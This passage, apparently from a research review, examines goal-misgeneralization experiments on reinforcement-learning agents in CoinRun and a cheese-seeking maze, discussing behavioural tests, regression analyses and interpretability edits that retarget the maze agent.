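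In DeepMind's version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the last part of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Steps of that size allow at most three positions in the last 20%, so the coin was short of the end in a large share of the training levels. It was therefore away from the end much more often than in the 2% experiment, but within a smaller area.

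During training, these agents never saw a coin in the first four fifths of a level, but they collected coins there at test. A policy of heading for the last fifth of the level would have failed, so the agents must have learned something about the coin itself. It is still unclear whether they learned a goal, because a CoinRun agent travels through the whole level anyway, and the rule "move right, and touch any coin you come to" would do nearly as well as a stable aim of getting the coin.

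Koch and colleagues suggested that the original training settled on moving right because it is simple. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, explains why simplicity might matter. A simpler policy constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it, and a training process that searches for any setting that works is more likely to find one of them. The post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end". By the same reasoning, "move right" should be more likely than either, because it doesn't require the network to recognise the end.

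The two describe their idea as a guess and ran no experiments. One reader objected that the order in which a network learns behaviours may matter more than how many parameter settings produce them. Moving right probably earns reward very early in training, when the agent is still clumsy, because it is useful in every level from the first step. Either account fits the 2% result, since in both the agent learns to move right easily and keeps doing so only as long as training hardly ever penalises it.

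### Coins and walls inside the network

Looking inside the network might settle what the agent's behaviour leaves open, if some part of the network detected coins and drove the agent towards them, or did something similar for walls. Before the misgeneralization experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. Its network was trained on ordinary levels for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues' agents.

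They concentrated on the third of the network's five image-processing layers, where the channels were easiest to interpret. They grouped the channels into a small number of features, then looked up which game images activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded to coins, another to long left-facing walls like the one at the end of a level, and others to buzzsaws and enemies. Next they calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate, which in this game amounts to the discounted chance of finishing the level. Coins generally raised it. At one point a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature by mistake, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

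On this evidence alone, one might conclude that the agent values coins. Koch and colleagues later ran the same published network on levels with moved coins. It ignored them and went to the end of the level, just as their own agents did. (Hilton and colleagues had used the original version of the game, which differs slightly from the Procgen version that Koch and colleagues modified, so the coin's position was not the only thing that was new to the network.)

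Hilton and colleagues had described the reason for caution. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so the critic can divide the credit between them in any way that gives the right total. In their toy example, the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with about the same results in training. The 950 images that Langosco and colleagues used include scenes where the coin and the wall do not appear together. In terms of the toy example, their critic seems to give close to the full 2% to the wall, or to whatever else marks the end, and close to nothing to the coin.

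The mistaken coin is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it lay beside a wall, as real coins did throughout training. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, which work well on training images and unpredictably on others. Such a feature might respond to a coin near a wall and much less to one on open ground. Koch and colleagues used the same tools on levels with moved coins, and their results fit this. The coin generally stopped adding to the estimate, and coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They thought this too inconclusive to say how the network detects coins. The method shows only the images that activate a feature most, so the feature can also respond to many other things.

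*Understanding RL Vision* also reports that the game always draws the agent in the middle of the picture, and that in training a coin never appears in the left half. In the run where the agent ignores a coin behind it and jumps at the wall, it is therefore seeing an image it has never had to respond to. We learn from this that training never taught the agent to turn back, but little about how it ranks coins against walls.

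Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached the stronger conclusion that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. They then let the first agent hand control to the expert one step at a time whenever its choice of action was uncertain, and tested it on 1,000 levels with moved coins.

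The agent rarely asked for help when it met the misplaced coin, and asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise there that no coin is coming. The explanation could also be simpler. In training, the level ended when the agent reached that spot, so it had never had to choose an action there.

A further experiment gives evidence that the first agent's internal state lacks information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the levels with moved coins to decide, at each step, whether the first agent or the expert should act. The network that received the screen image called in the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the first agent's internal state, taken from its second-to-last layer, and called in the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without.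 Its decisions seemed to depend on ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie and where it helps to have an expert judge the jump.

The contrast doesn't show that the information is missing. Both networks scored far better than every other method in the study, and even better than the expert playing alone. Asking for help at ledges was already a very good strategy, so training put little pressure on the second network to extract a faint coin signal, if there was one. A direct test would train a classifier to predict from the agent's internal state whether a coin is in view. The result is also compatible with that of Hilton and colleagues, who found their coin feature in a middle layer of a different network. A network can detect coins in earlier layers and drop the information before it chooses an action, which is roughly what one would expect of an agent that could always rely on moving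 right during training.

Hilton and colleagues also developed a tool that could test the actor directly. They edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the agent's other abilities stayed intact. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. They also removed the feature for enemies moving left. Removing the wall feature would be informative, because an agent that steers by the wall should start making mistakes near the end of the level, while one that just moves right should be almost unaffected.

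### What the agent can be said to want

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal test of intention, under which an agent intended an outcome only if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent travels to the end whether or not it is certain to get the coin, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places do change course when the coin is right in front of them, so they did intend to get it. The analysis adds no experiment to the results Shah and colleagues reported, but it makes the claim about the coin precise.

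Applying the same reasoning to the end of the level is instructive. At the permeable wall, the agent had already reached the end, so that outcome was guaranteed, and its behaviour did not change. It went on moving right in all 114 cases. By this standard, it did not intend to reach the wall either. What remains is a choice between the goal of being as far right as possible and the habit of moving right, and the experiments so far don't separate those two:

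| Description of the agent | Coin moved to mid-level | Permeable end wall | Level whose end lies to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stops or turns back | Goes left to the wall |
| Be as far right as possible | Runs past the coin | Goes through | Goes right, with detours where needed |
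| Press right and dodge obstacles | Runs past the coin | Goes through | Goes right and gets stuck |
| **What the agent did** | Mostly ran past the coin | Went through, 114 of 114 | No test so far |

A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points to testing the agent on a level where it doesn't start at the left edge or where the end isn't on the right. None of the CoinRun studies described here ran this test. Separating the third row from the fourth would also require the route to the level's rightmost point to double back, as in the folded corridor.

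Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, whatever goes on inside the agent. In this weak sense, one can still say that the agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level, but which goals fit its behaviour can change with the setting. In an ordinary level with a moved coin, its behaviour is consistent with both "reach the end" and "move right". In a level with a permeable wall, it is still consistent with "move right", but not with "reach the wall and stop there".

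The agent moves right and copes well with whatever is in its way, and this description accounts for all the results so far without giving it a destination. The results don't establish that the agent wants to reach the end of the level and will find a way to get there. The actor's behaviour shows no sign of a target that it would steer back to, and the critic's preference for the wall does not control the agent's actions. The results also don't establish that the agent is indifferent to coins, since it saw them only at the end of levels during training, and a small amount of further training was enough to make it turn back for one.

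## The maze agent's choices between the corner and the cheese

The cheese maze exists in two versions. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent behind their main result with the cheese always in the top-right corner. The network that other researchers analyzed in 2023 also came from Langosco's team, but it had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right block of 5 by 5 squares. In the fixed-corner version, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward throughout training. In the 5 by 5 version, an agent that went to the corner and stopped there would have missed most of its rewards. If the agent trained on that version still heads for the corner at test, we can't explain this by saying that the two goals earned the same reward in training.

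### From a fixed corner to a training region

In both versions, the mouse starts at the bottom left of the maze, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the game. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The game pads the smaller ones with wall so the picture is always the same size.

Langosco and colleagues trained mice with the cheese placed in corner regions of size 1 to 16, then tested each mouse on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Mice trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but location still influenced their behavior until the region was large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese once the region was larger than one square. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who led the 2023 work, later found runs in which even the mouse trained with a 15 by 15 region passed up the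 cheese. That region covers all of any maze up to 15 by 15, so this mouse had encountered cheese in every part of many mazes.

DeepMind's CoinRun agents generalized better from a narrow region than the mouse did, probably because their coins lay on their route, while the mouse has to leave its route to get the cheese.

The 2023 researchers left out the networks with regions of size 1 and 2 because these did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

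That limits what we can conclude from the 2023 findings about the headline agent, which had a region of size 1. Everything below about weighing the corner against the cheese concerns mice with a somewhat larger region.

### What the mouse does at a fork

In March 2023, Turner, Mini and colleagues published a first analysis of the 5 by 5 network as a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. That October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a paper with the same title.

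Both depend on the fact that these mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from the start to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same at first, and the square where they split is called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the run provides no evidence about which of the two the mouse prefers.

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and let the network play each one once. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. So even when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, this network usually leaves the route to the corner to fetch it.

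The researchers then asked which features of a maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Ten of their eleven features were distances between landmarks, measured in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the picture.

Always guessing that the mouse will choose the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. Six features each predict its choice better than that, and all six measure how far the cheese is from the corner or from the decision square. The four distances between the decision square and the corner do no better than always guessing "cheese", and neither does the position of the cheese in the picture. The game pads small mazes, so their corners fall in different parts of the picture. The results therefore suggest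 that the mouse responds to the corner of the maze it is in, not to a fixed part of the screen.

Three distances held up across the team's various regressions. Together they predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes:

| Distance | Coefficient | What it means | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | The mouse goes for cheese more often when it lies near the corner | 75.9% |
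| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | It goes more often when the walk is short | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | It goes more often when the cheese looks near, even if the walk is the same | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances removes a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing the same outcome. The predictions are still wrong in more than one maze in six. Some of those errors are probably unavoidable, because the mouse picks its moves at random from a set of probabilities and could go either way in the same maze.

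The location of the cheese relative to the corner matters most. Mini and colleagues treat this as a fact about which goal the mouse pursues, but it could partly reflect skill. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze, so the mouse may be worse at finding routes to cheese elsewhere. The regression can't separate a mouse that prefers the corner from one that can't find its way to distant cheese.

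It also records only whether the mouse got the cheese, but in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In one maze that the team used as a standard example, the mouse settles far below the top-right region. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such runs as exceptions, but later concluded that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals are richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right".

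### Why straight-line distance should not matter

Suppose the mouse had a coherent goal of the simplest kind, with a fixed value *C* for the cheese, a fixed value *K* for the corner, and a discount γ for each step of delay. If the cheese is *a* steps from the decision square and the corner is *b* steps away, the mouse prefers the cheese when

*C*γᵃ > *K*γᵇ, or equivalently log(*C*/*K*) + (*b* − *a*) · log(1/γ) > 0

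This condition depends only on the two walking distances. The mouse should choose the cheese whenever it is nearer than the corner by some fixed margin, which may be negative.

Suppose two mazes each have the corner 20 steps from the decision square and the cheese ten steps from it. In maze A, the cheese is at the end of a straight corridor. In maze B, the corridor runs four squares up, two across and four down, so the cheese is only two squares from the decision square, behind a wall. At the training discount of 0.999, the cheese is worth 0.990*C* and the corner 0.980*K* in both mazes, so the mouse should make the same choice in both. If it goes for the cheese more often in maze B, something other than the length of the walk influences it. The network receives the whole maze as input at every step, so the cheese's straight-line distance gives it no extra information about the route.

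Walking distance also seems to affect the mouse's choices more than discounting would explain. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a difference of 40 steps changes the relative value of the two targets by only about 4%. Unless the mouse valued the cheese and the corner almost equally, the length of the walk would rarely determine which one it chose.

Even if the mouse ignored the length of the walk, a longer walk could lower its success rate, because its moves are partly random and each extra step is another chance to go astray. If each step had a 3% chance of losing the cheese, the mouse would reach it 86% of the time from five steps away and 54% from twenty. The team therefore also edited mazes by hand and measured the probability that the mouse's first move was towards the cheese. Lengthening the walk while keeping the straight-line distances the same reliably lowered that probability,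 so the mouse does respond to the length of the walk.

Another pair of mazes from the forum post is harder to reconcile with the simple formula. In one, the mouse takes a detour of four squares for the cheese near the corner. In the other, it refuses a detour of two squares for cheese further from the corner. Under the formula, this could happen only if the corner were more than two steps nearer in the maze where the mouse refused. But the decision square in that maze, two steps from the cheese, was almost certainly further from the corner too, which under the formula should have made the cheese more attractive.

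### How far to trust the regression

Dan Braun, a reader of the forum post, warned against interpreting the coefficients of correlated features, since even their signs can mislead. His warning applies to the two distances from the decision square to the cheese, which have a correlation of 0.886, so about 78% of the variation in one is predictable from the other. There are few mazes in which one distance is long and the other short, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its fit.

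Mini and colleagues replied by checking whether the signs were stable. They ran the regression on all six useful features with 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three distances in the table never changed sign. Those three also kept their signs in 200 regressions on random subsets of the six features. The paper's own table of coefficients gives one of the three a plus sign, probably a misprint, since the team's earlier figures have a minus. The team had consulted a statistician, who knew of no simple rigorous method for their situation, and they call their procedure non-rigorous.

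A coefficient's sign can be stable even if the feature doesn't improve predictions. When Turner and colleagues ran another 10,000 mazes, dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. Their other results reproduced, and they could not explain why this one had not.

Results from the other networks raise the same doubt. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the mice with regions of size 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The walking distance and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a coefficient of exactly zero in three networks, a positive coefficient in another, and one within 0.05 of zero in two more. A weak effect could easily disappear with so few mazes per network, but these results don't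 support a general rule that straight-line distance affects the choice.

In March, the team included this effect in the summary of its forum post. By April, Turner regretted giving it that prominence, and the team rated the evidence for it as weak, though they remained very confident about the other two distances. The main text of the October paper presents the effect as a sign that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, while the appendix is more cautious. The April assessment fits the evidence best.

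There is also reason to doubt one of the team's exclusions. In March, a fourth feature had puzzled them, the distance between the decision square and the corner region. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was greater, which was the opposite of what they expected. The feature had the expected sign when used alone, and they later dismissed it and similar features because their signs flipped when other features were included.

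But the simple formula predicts such flips. In a maze without loops, the walk from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so it is *a* + *b* steps long, and *b* − *a* = (*a* + *b*) − 2*a*. If the mouse compares the two walks, a longer walk from the cheese to the corner should count in favour of the cheese once the regression controls for *a*. On its own, it can still count against the cheese, because it includes *a*. The regression on all six features fits this pattern, with coefficients of +1.142 for the walk from the cheese to the corner and −1.200 for the walk from the decision square to the cheese.

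One commenter made a similar point about the March result, that a longer walk to the corner ought to make the mouse less likely to go there. The regression result suggests that the mouse may weigh the two walks against each other as well as respond to where the cheese is, but only weakly, because strong correlations among the six features make any single coefficient unreliable. The result also can't justify the formula, because the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has the largest coefficient in the same regression (−2.522).

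### Is "go to the corner" a goal that training could have selected?

In the discussion under the forum post, Turner used the 5 by 5 network to argue against the common view that training first selects the policies that earn the most reward, and that the network's inductive biases only break ties among them. This view fits the fixed-corner mouse, because "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward and the network happens to learn the first.

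There is no such tie for the 5 by 5 mouse, because reaching the top-right region doesn't earn the reward unless the mouse also finds the cheese. If reward took strict priority, the corner goal should have dropped out in training, and the mouse should always go to the cheese. Instead, it reaches the cheese in some test mazes and heads for the corner in others. Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, which become active in different situations and don't all maximize reward on their own. He claims this refutes only the extremely confident version of the view that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals.

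One commenter asked whether anyone believes that inductive biases only break ties. If that were true, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its training data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that.

The objection is fair against the strict version. But Turner's example still corrects the looser assumption that a misgeneralizing agent must have learned a single goal that fits its training reward perfectly, because the corner attracts the mouse even though it does not fit that reward perfectly.

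The result counts less clearly against selection for reward as such. A policy of heading for the top-right region, then going to the cheese once near it, would have earned almost all the available reward in training. Neither half alone would have done so in every maze, but training only scored the two together. Training also did not determine how strongly cheese should attract the mouse elsewhere in the maze, because the mouse never saw cheese there. A mouse that follows cheese reliably near the corner and less reliably elsewhere is therefore compatible with strong selection for reward, though not with the idea that selection produces one clean goal.

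### Shards or a utility function

Turner prefers to explain the mouse's behavior with shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning produces many separate decision-making parts, called shards. Each becomes active in situations like those in which it led to reward. On this account, the mouse has something like a cheese shard and a corner shard. The cheese shard is strongest when the cheese is near the corner, because that is where the mouse used to find it.

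The theory's predictions had mixed success:

- The team expected cheese near the corner to attract the mouse more strongly, and this is the best-supported effect in the data.
- Turner had proposed, before the project began, to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after accounting for the walk. This is the effect that disappeared in the second batch.
- The team also expected the mouse to go for cheese more often when the decision square itself was near the corner, since that too resembles training. The data do not bear this out.

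The rival explanation is that a single utility function, a fixed scoring rule, accounts for all the mouse's choices. A function with constant values for the cheese and the corner fails because it cannot explain the strongest effect. The team conceded that a more sophisticated function might succeed, and sketched one. In it, the mouse gains some value every turn, and more the closer it is to the corner, while cheese adds a constant amount. The mouse discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

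Under this rule, the mouse loses little by fetching cheese near the corner, because it keeps collecting nearly full value on the way, while fetching distant cheese means a long stretch at low value. That could produce both of the well-supported effects without any shards. The assumption about the end of the game is odd but necessary, since a mouse that knew the cheese ends the game would expect to lose the value it could collect at the corner. The team doubted that such a model would hold up quantitatively but thought it deserved a fair test, which they did not run.

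It is always possible to fit some utility function after the fact, as with the devices and agents of Orseau and colleagues, so a fit alone would be weak evidence that the mouse pursues a goal. It is more useful to compare how much adjustment each description needs to predict the mouse's behavior in new mazes. The team thinks it is clear that no reasonable utility function describes the mouse perfectly, and sees the open question as which approximation is best.

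One critic suspected that the mixed behaviour reflected the training more than how agents form goals. He predicted that a stronger learning algorithm would produce a mouse that reaches the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and that spreading the training cheese over scattered squares would produce one that simply seeks cheese. Turner doubted the first prediction. A version of the network with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time, so the full network has at least four times the capacity the task needs. But he agreed that scattered cheese would probably bring the mouse closer to seeking cheese everywhere.

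A sharper test would follow the mouse beyond the decision square. Under the fixed-value formula, each step towards the cheese shortens that walk by one and lengthens the walk to the corner by one, so *b* − *a* grows by two and the preference for the cheese gets stronger. Each step towards the corner likewise strengthens the preference for the corner. A mouse with fixed values should therefore never turn back partway, apart from random slips, while one whose priorities depend on where it stands might set off for the cheese and then turn back. The team weakly suspected that their mouse is inconsistent in this way, but the regression data include only one outcome per maze. Checking would require the network's action probabilities at every square of the same maze.

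## Inside the maze network: what it represents and what drives its moves

The regression uses only features of the maze to predict where the 5 by 5 mouse goes. Mini and colleagues also had the network itself, so they could record the numbers it computes between the picture and the move, and overwrite some of them to see whether the mouse went somewhere else. This let them test for a goal in the stricter sense, an internal representation that drives the mouse's choices.

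The network takes in the maze as a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights, which stay fixed after training. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each place. The grid is called a channel, and the numbers in it are called activations. The activations change with every picture.

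Each activation in the earlier layers depends only on a patch of the picture, and the patches grow from layer to layer. Only the last few layers, which are fully connected, can combine information from the whole maze. They output a probability for each of the mouse's five actions (moving in one of the four directions or staying put).

Because the network has no memory, the mouse can pursue a target steadily only if the network's outputs are consistent from one square to the next.

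### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team focused on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The game grid is 25 by 25 squares, so each activation covers an area a little over one and a half squares wide.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved to the left, the positive patch moved with it. The team found eleven such channels by eye. Setting channel 55 to zero made the mouse pursue cheese slightly less in dozens of mazes and had no other visible effect. The effect was probably small because the other ten channels carry much the same information.

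A channel can respond to the cheese and still carry other information, such as the position of nearby walls. To check for this, the team ran the network on maze A but replaced the activations of the eleven channels at the middle layer with their activations from maze B. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should behave as if the cheese in maze A had moved to its position in maze B.

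In 200 mazes, the team checked whether the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square. The swap changed it in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in maze B, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's choice mostly through the position of the cheese, but the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

The 40% is harder to interpret, because moving the cheese doesn't always change the best move, and the network's other channels still represent the real cheese. We would need to know how often the most likely action changes when the real cheese moves to the new location. The direction of the change also matters. In the team's published examples, the mouse usually headed for swapped-in cheese near the top-right corner, but when the swapped-in cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse mostly headed for the top right.

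A second measure gives weaker support. For 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, about 70% of the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels remains when the cheese is in the same place. Turner found this result somewhat weaker than he would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. The team suspects it selected channels that strongly influence the mouse's moves in general, because it picked them by eye.

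A reader of the March post pointed out that this average gives every square the same weight, so many tiny changes in unimportant squares can hide a few important changes. The figures at the decision square are more relevant to which target the mouse chooses.

### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, a false value should send the mouse to the wrong place. The team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation. Changing where an agent goes without retraining it is called retargeting.

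Steering the mouse worked best for targets in the upper right. In the discussion under the March post, a team member estimated off the cuff that in the largest mazes, changing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

To measure this systematically, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. For a target *n* steps from the start, they multiplied the probabilities of the *n* correct moves and took the *n*th root:

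*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

If a target is two steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Taking the root makes the scores of near and distant targets comparable.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the team changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. Its chance of eventually reaching the end is higher because it can stand still or step back and then continue.

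Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network probably has other ways of seeking cheese outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but the edits may also have worked less well because they put one large number in a channel where real cheese produces a pattern of activations.

With every method, the mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. The edits also raised the probability of reaching these squares, but from a lower baseline. The mouse often ignores real cheese there too, so an edit that fails may have correctly changed where the network represents the cheese without making the mouse pursue it.

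Changing channel 88 had much the same effect as changing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to have influence only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team found preliminary evidence that later layers use channels 55 and 42 quite differently.

Retargeting also suggests that the network does not rely on cheese as a landmark for locating the top-right corner. It could have learned to do this, because the cheese was always near that corner in training. If it had, false cheese in some channels and real cheese in others might have badly confused its navigation. But the mouse kept finding its way through the maze, often to the false target.

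### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's first successful edit, made before they found channel 55, changed all 32,768 activations. Suppose the layer had only two activations, and that with the mouse at the start square their values were (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it. The difference, (1, 1), is the cheese vector. If the activations are (4, 6) when the mouse is at another square, subtracting the vector gives (3, 5), and the network finishes its computation with those values.

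At the start square, subtracting the vector trivially gives the activations of a maze without cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). But the team computed the vector only there and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. The result at other squares isn't guaranteed to match a maze without cheese.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector sharply lowered the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse then usually headed for the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect is not just the result of disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

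Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would have little effect because the network already detects the cheese there. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found that it transfers when the two positions are within about two squares of each other. In some mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did with no cheese. In a few others it did not, so hiding the cheese is a good approximation but not the full explanation.

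Turner later tried the same subtraction on the fourteen networks with other training regions. He had predicted, with 80% probability, that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on nearly all of them, though the networks with regions of size 1 and 2 had little or no cheese-seeking to remove. Turner concludes that cheese does not affect the decisions of the size 1 mouse. That mouse had the same training region as the one in the main experiment of Langosco and colleagues. On this evidence, the original mouse never learned to respond to cheese, because training didn't require it to, rather than learning to rank the corner above the cheese.

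Turner used another of Grietzer's observations to look for a similar way to influence the mouse's attraction to the corner. The mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the highest square it can reach there is closer to the corner of the game grid. In a small maze, padding separates that square from the corner. Turner therefore took a maze, cut a corridor through to the corner of the grid, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's to get the top-right vector.

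Adding the vector drew the mouse to the top right in a range of mazes, though the effect was usually weaker in small ones. In the standard example, where the mouse normally settles far below the corner, adding the vector made it go all the way up. Half the vector had a minor effect in that example, while five times the vector did little more than the vector itself. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left.

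Vectors also transferred between mazes, with some odd results. One from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. This would make sense if the vector marked a place in the picture, because a small maze's corner is nearer the middle of the picture than a large maze's.

Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector suggests an answer. The top-right vector comes from opening a corridor, so adding it may make the network respond as if the corridor were there. Subtracting it from a maze without the corridor would then do little because there is no corridor signal to remove, just as adding the cheese vector does little when the cheese is already visible. On this explanation, both vectors change which features of the maze the network detects, not how strongly the cheese or the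 corner attracts the mouse. Turner and his colleagues instead suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. Adding the vector in a maze that already has an open corridor to the corner of the grid could help distinguish these explanations. The vector should still strengthen the attraction if it raises the priority, but should do little if it only signals an open corridor.

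When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse showed both effects. This surprised them, since training had never required the network to handle such edits.

### Channels that signal a direction

The eleven channels show how the network locates the cheese, but not how it uses that location to choose a move. In mid-2023, another researcher started from the other end of the network, at the last convolutional layer, and compared pairs of mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the way to the cheese is up in one maze and right in the other. Any part of the network that helps to choose between up and right should have different activations in the two mazes.

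In a set of eight mazes made from one pair and its rotations, channel 121's activations added up to more than 35 in the two where the path to the cheese led up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six. In random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was outside that region and the sum was above 30 at a decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually led it away from the cheese.

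Channel 73 does the same for "right". At decision squares where its sum was above 30, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, whether the cheese was inside or outside the training region. Going right always led to the cheese when it was inside the region, but when it was outside, going right led to the cheese in 33% of mazes and to the top-right corner in 65%.

Distance may explain some of this contrast, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, and the researcher did not control for that. But the final layers respond to a strong "right" signal in the same way in both settings, and the difference is in which route produces the signal.

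To test whether the signal causes the move, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so the mouse seldom needed to go up. The edited mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes and the original mouse in 40%, a difference far too large to be chance. In 15.7% of mazes only the edited mouse found it, and in 3.5% only the original did. The published percentages for the four possible outcomes add up to 98, so at least one is slightly off.

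This shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence that the channel is the source of the mouse's attraction to the corner, because in these mazes anything that makes the mouse go up less often should help it find the cheese, even lowering the probability of "up" at the output. If the cheese were in the top left, the same edit would probably make the mouse find it less often.

The researcher hypothesizes that many components of the network each raise the score of an action and that the final layers add these contributions together. Some components respond to the route to the cheese and others to the route to the corner, and the mouse is more likely to take the route with the larger total. For example, if the corner is up and the cheese is to the right, one component might add 2.0 to the score for "right" while two others add 1.5 and 1.0 to the score for "up". If the network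 turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the odds of "up" against "right" are e^(2.5 − 2.0), or about 1.65 to 1, so the mouse goes up 62% of the time. Removing the component that adds 1.0 reverses the odds, and the mouse then goes right 62% of the time. The real final layers do more than add, so this is only a rough model.

The hypothesis explains why switching off one part of the network rarely eliminates a behaviour. When the researcher set 16 of the seemingly most important channels to zero, the mouse's moves changed a lot, but in the example maze it would still have gone to the cheese. The hypothesis also explains how the mouse can choose between two targets without any part of the network ranking them. The ranking results from the components' combined effects and can change from square to square as different components become active.

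This is close to what shard theory predicts, but it doesn't rule out a coherent goal, since many influences could in principle add up to one fixed set of trade-offs. Following the mouse past the decision square would also test this.

The researcher also made what they called a wild guess about where the components for the corner come from. Early in training, the network may have learned to go to the top right, which often brought the mouse close to the cheese. It may then have learned to go to the cheese itself, and training stopped once it succeeded every time, before the older tendency had disappeared.

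### Is a cheese-tracking channel a motivation or a belief?

In the March post, Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why they did not call it the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should first change the mouse's model of where the cheese is, and need not change its motivation at all.

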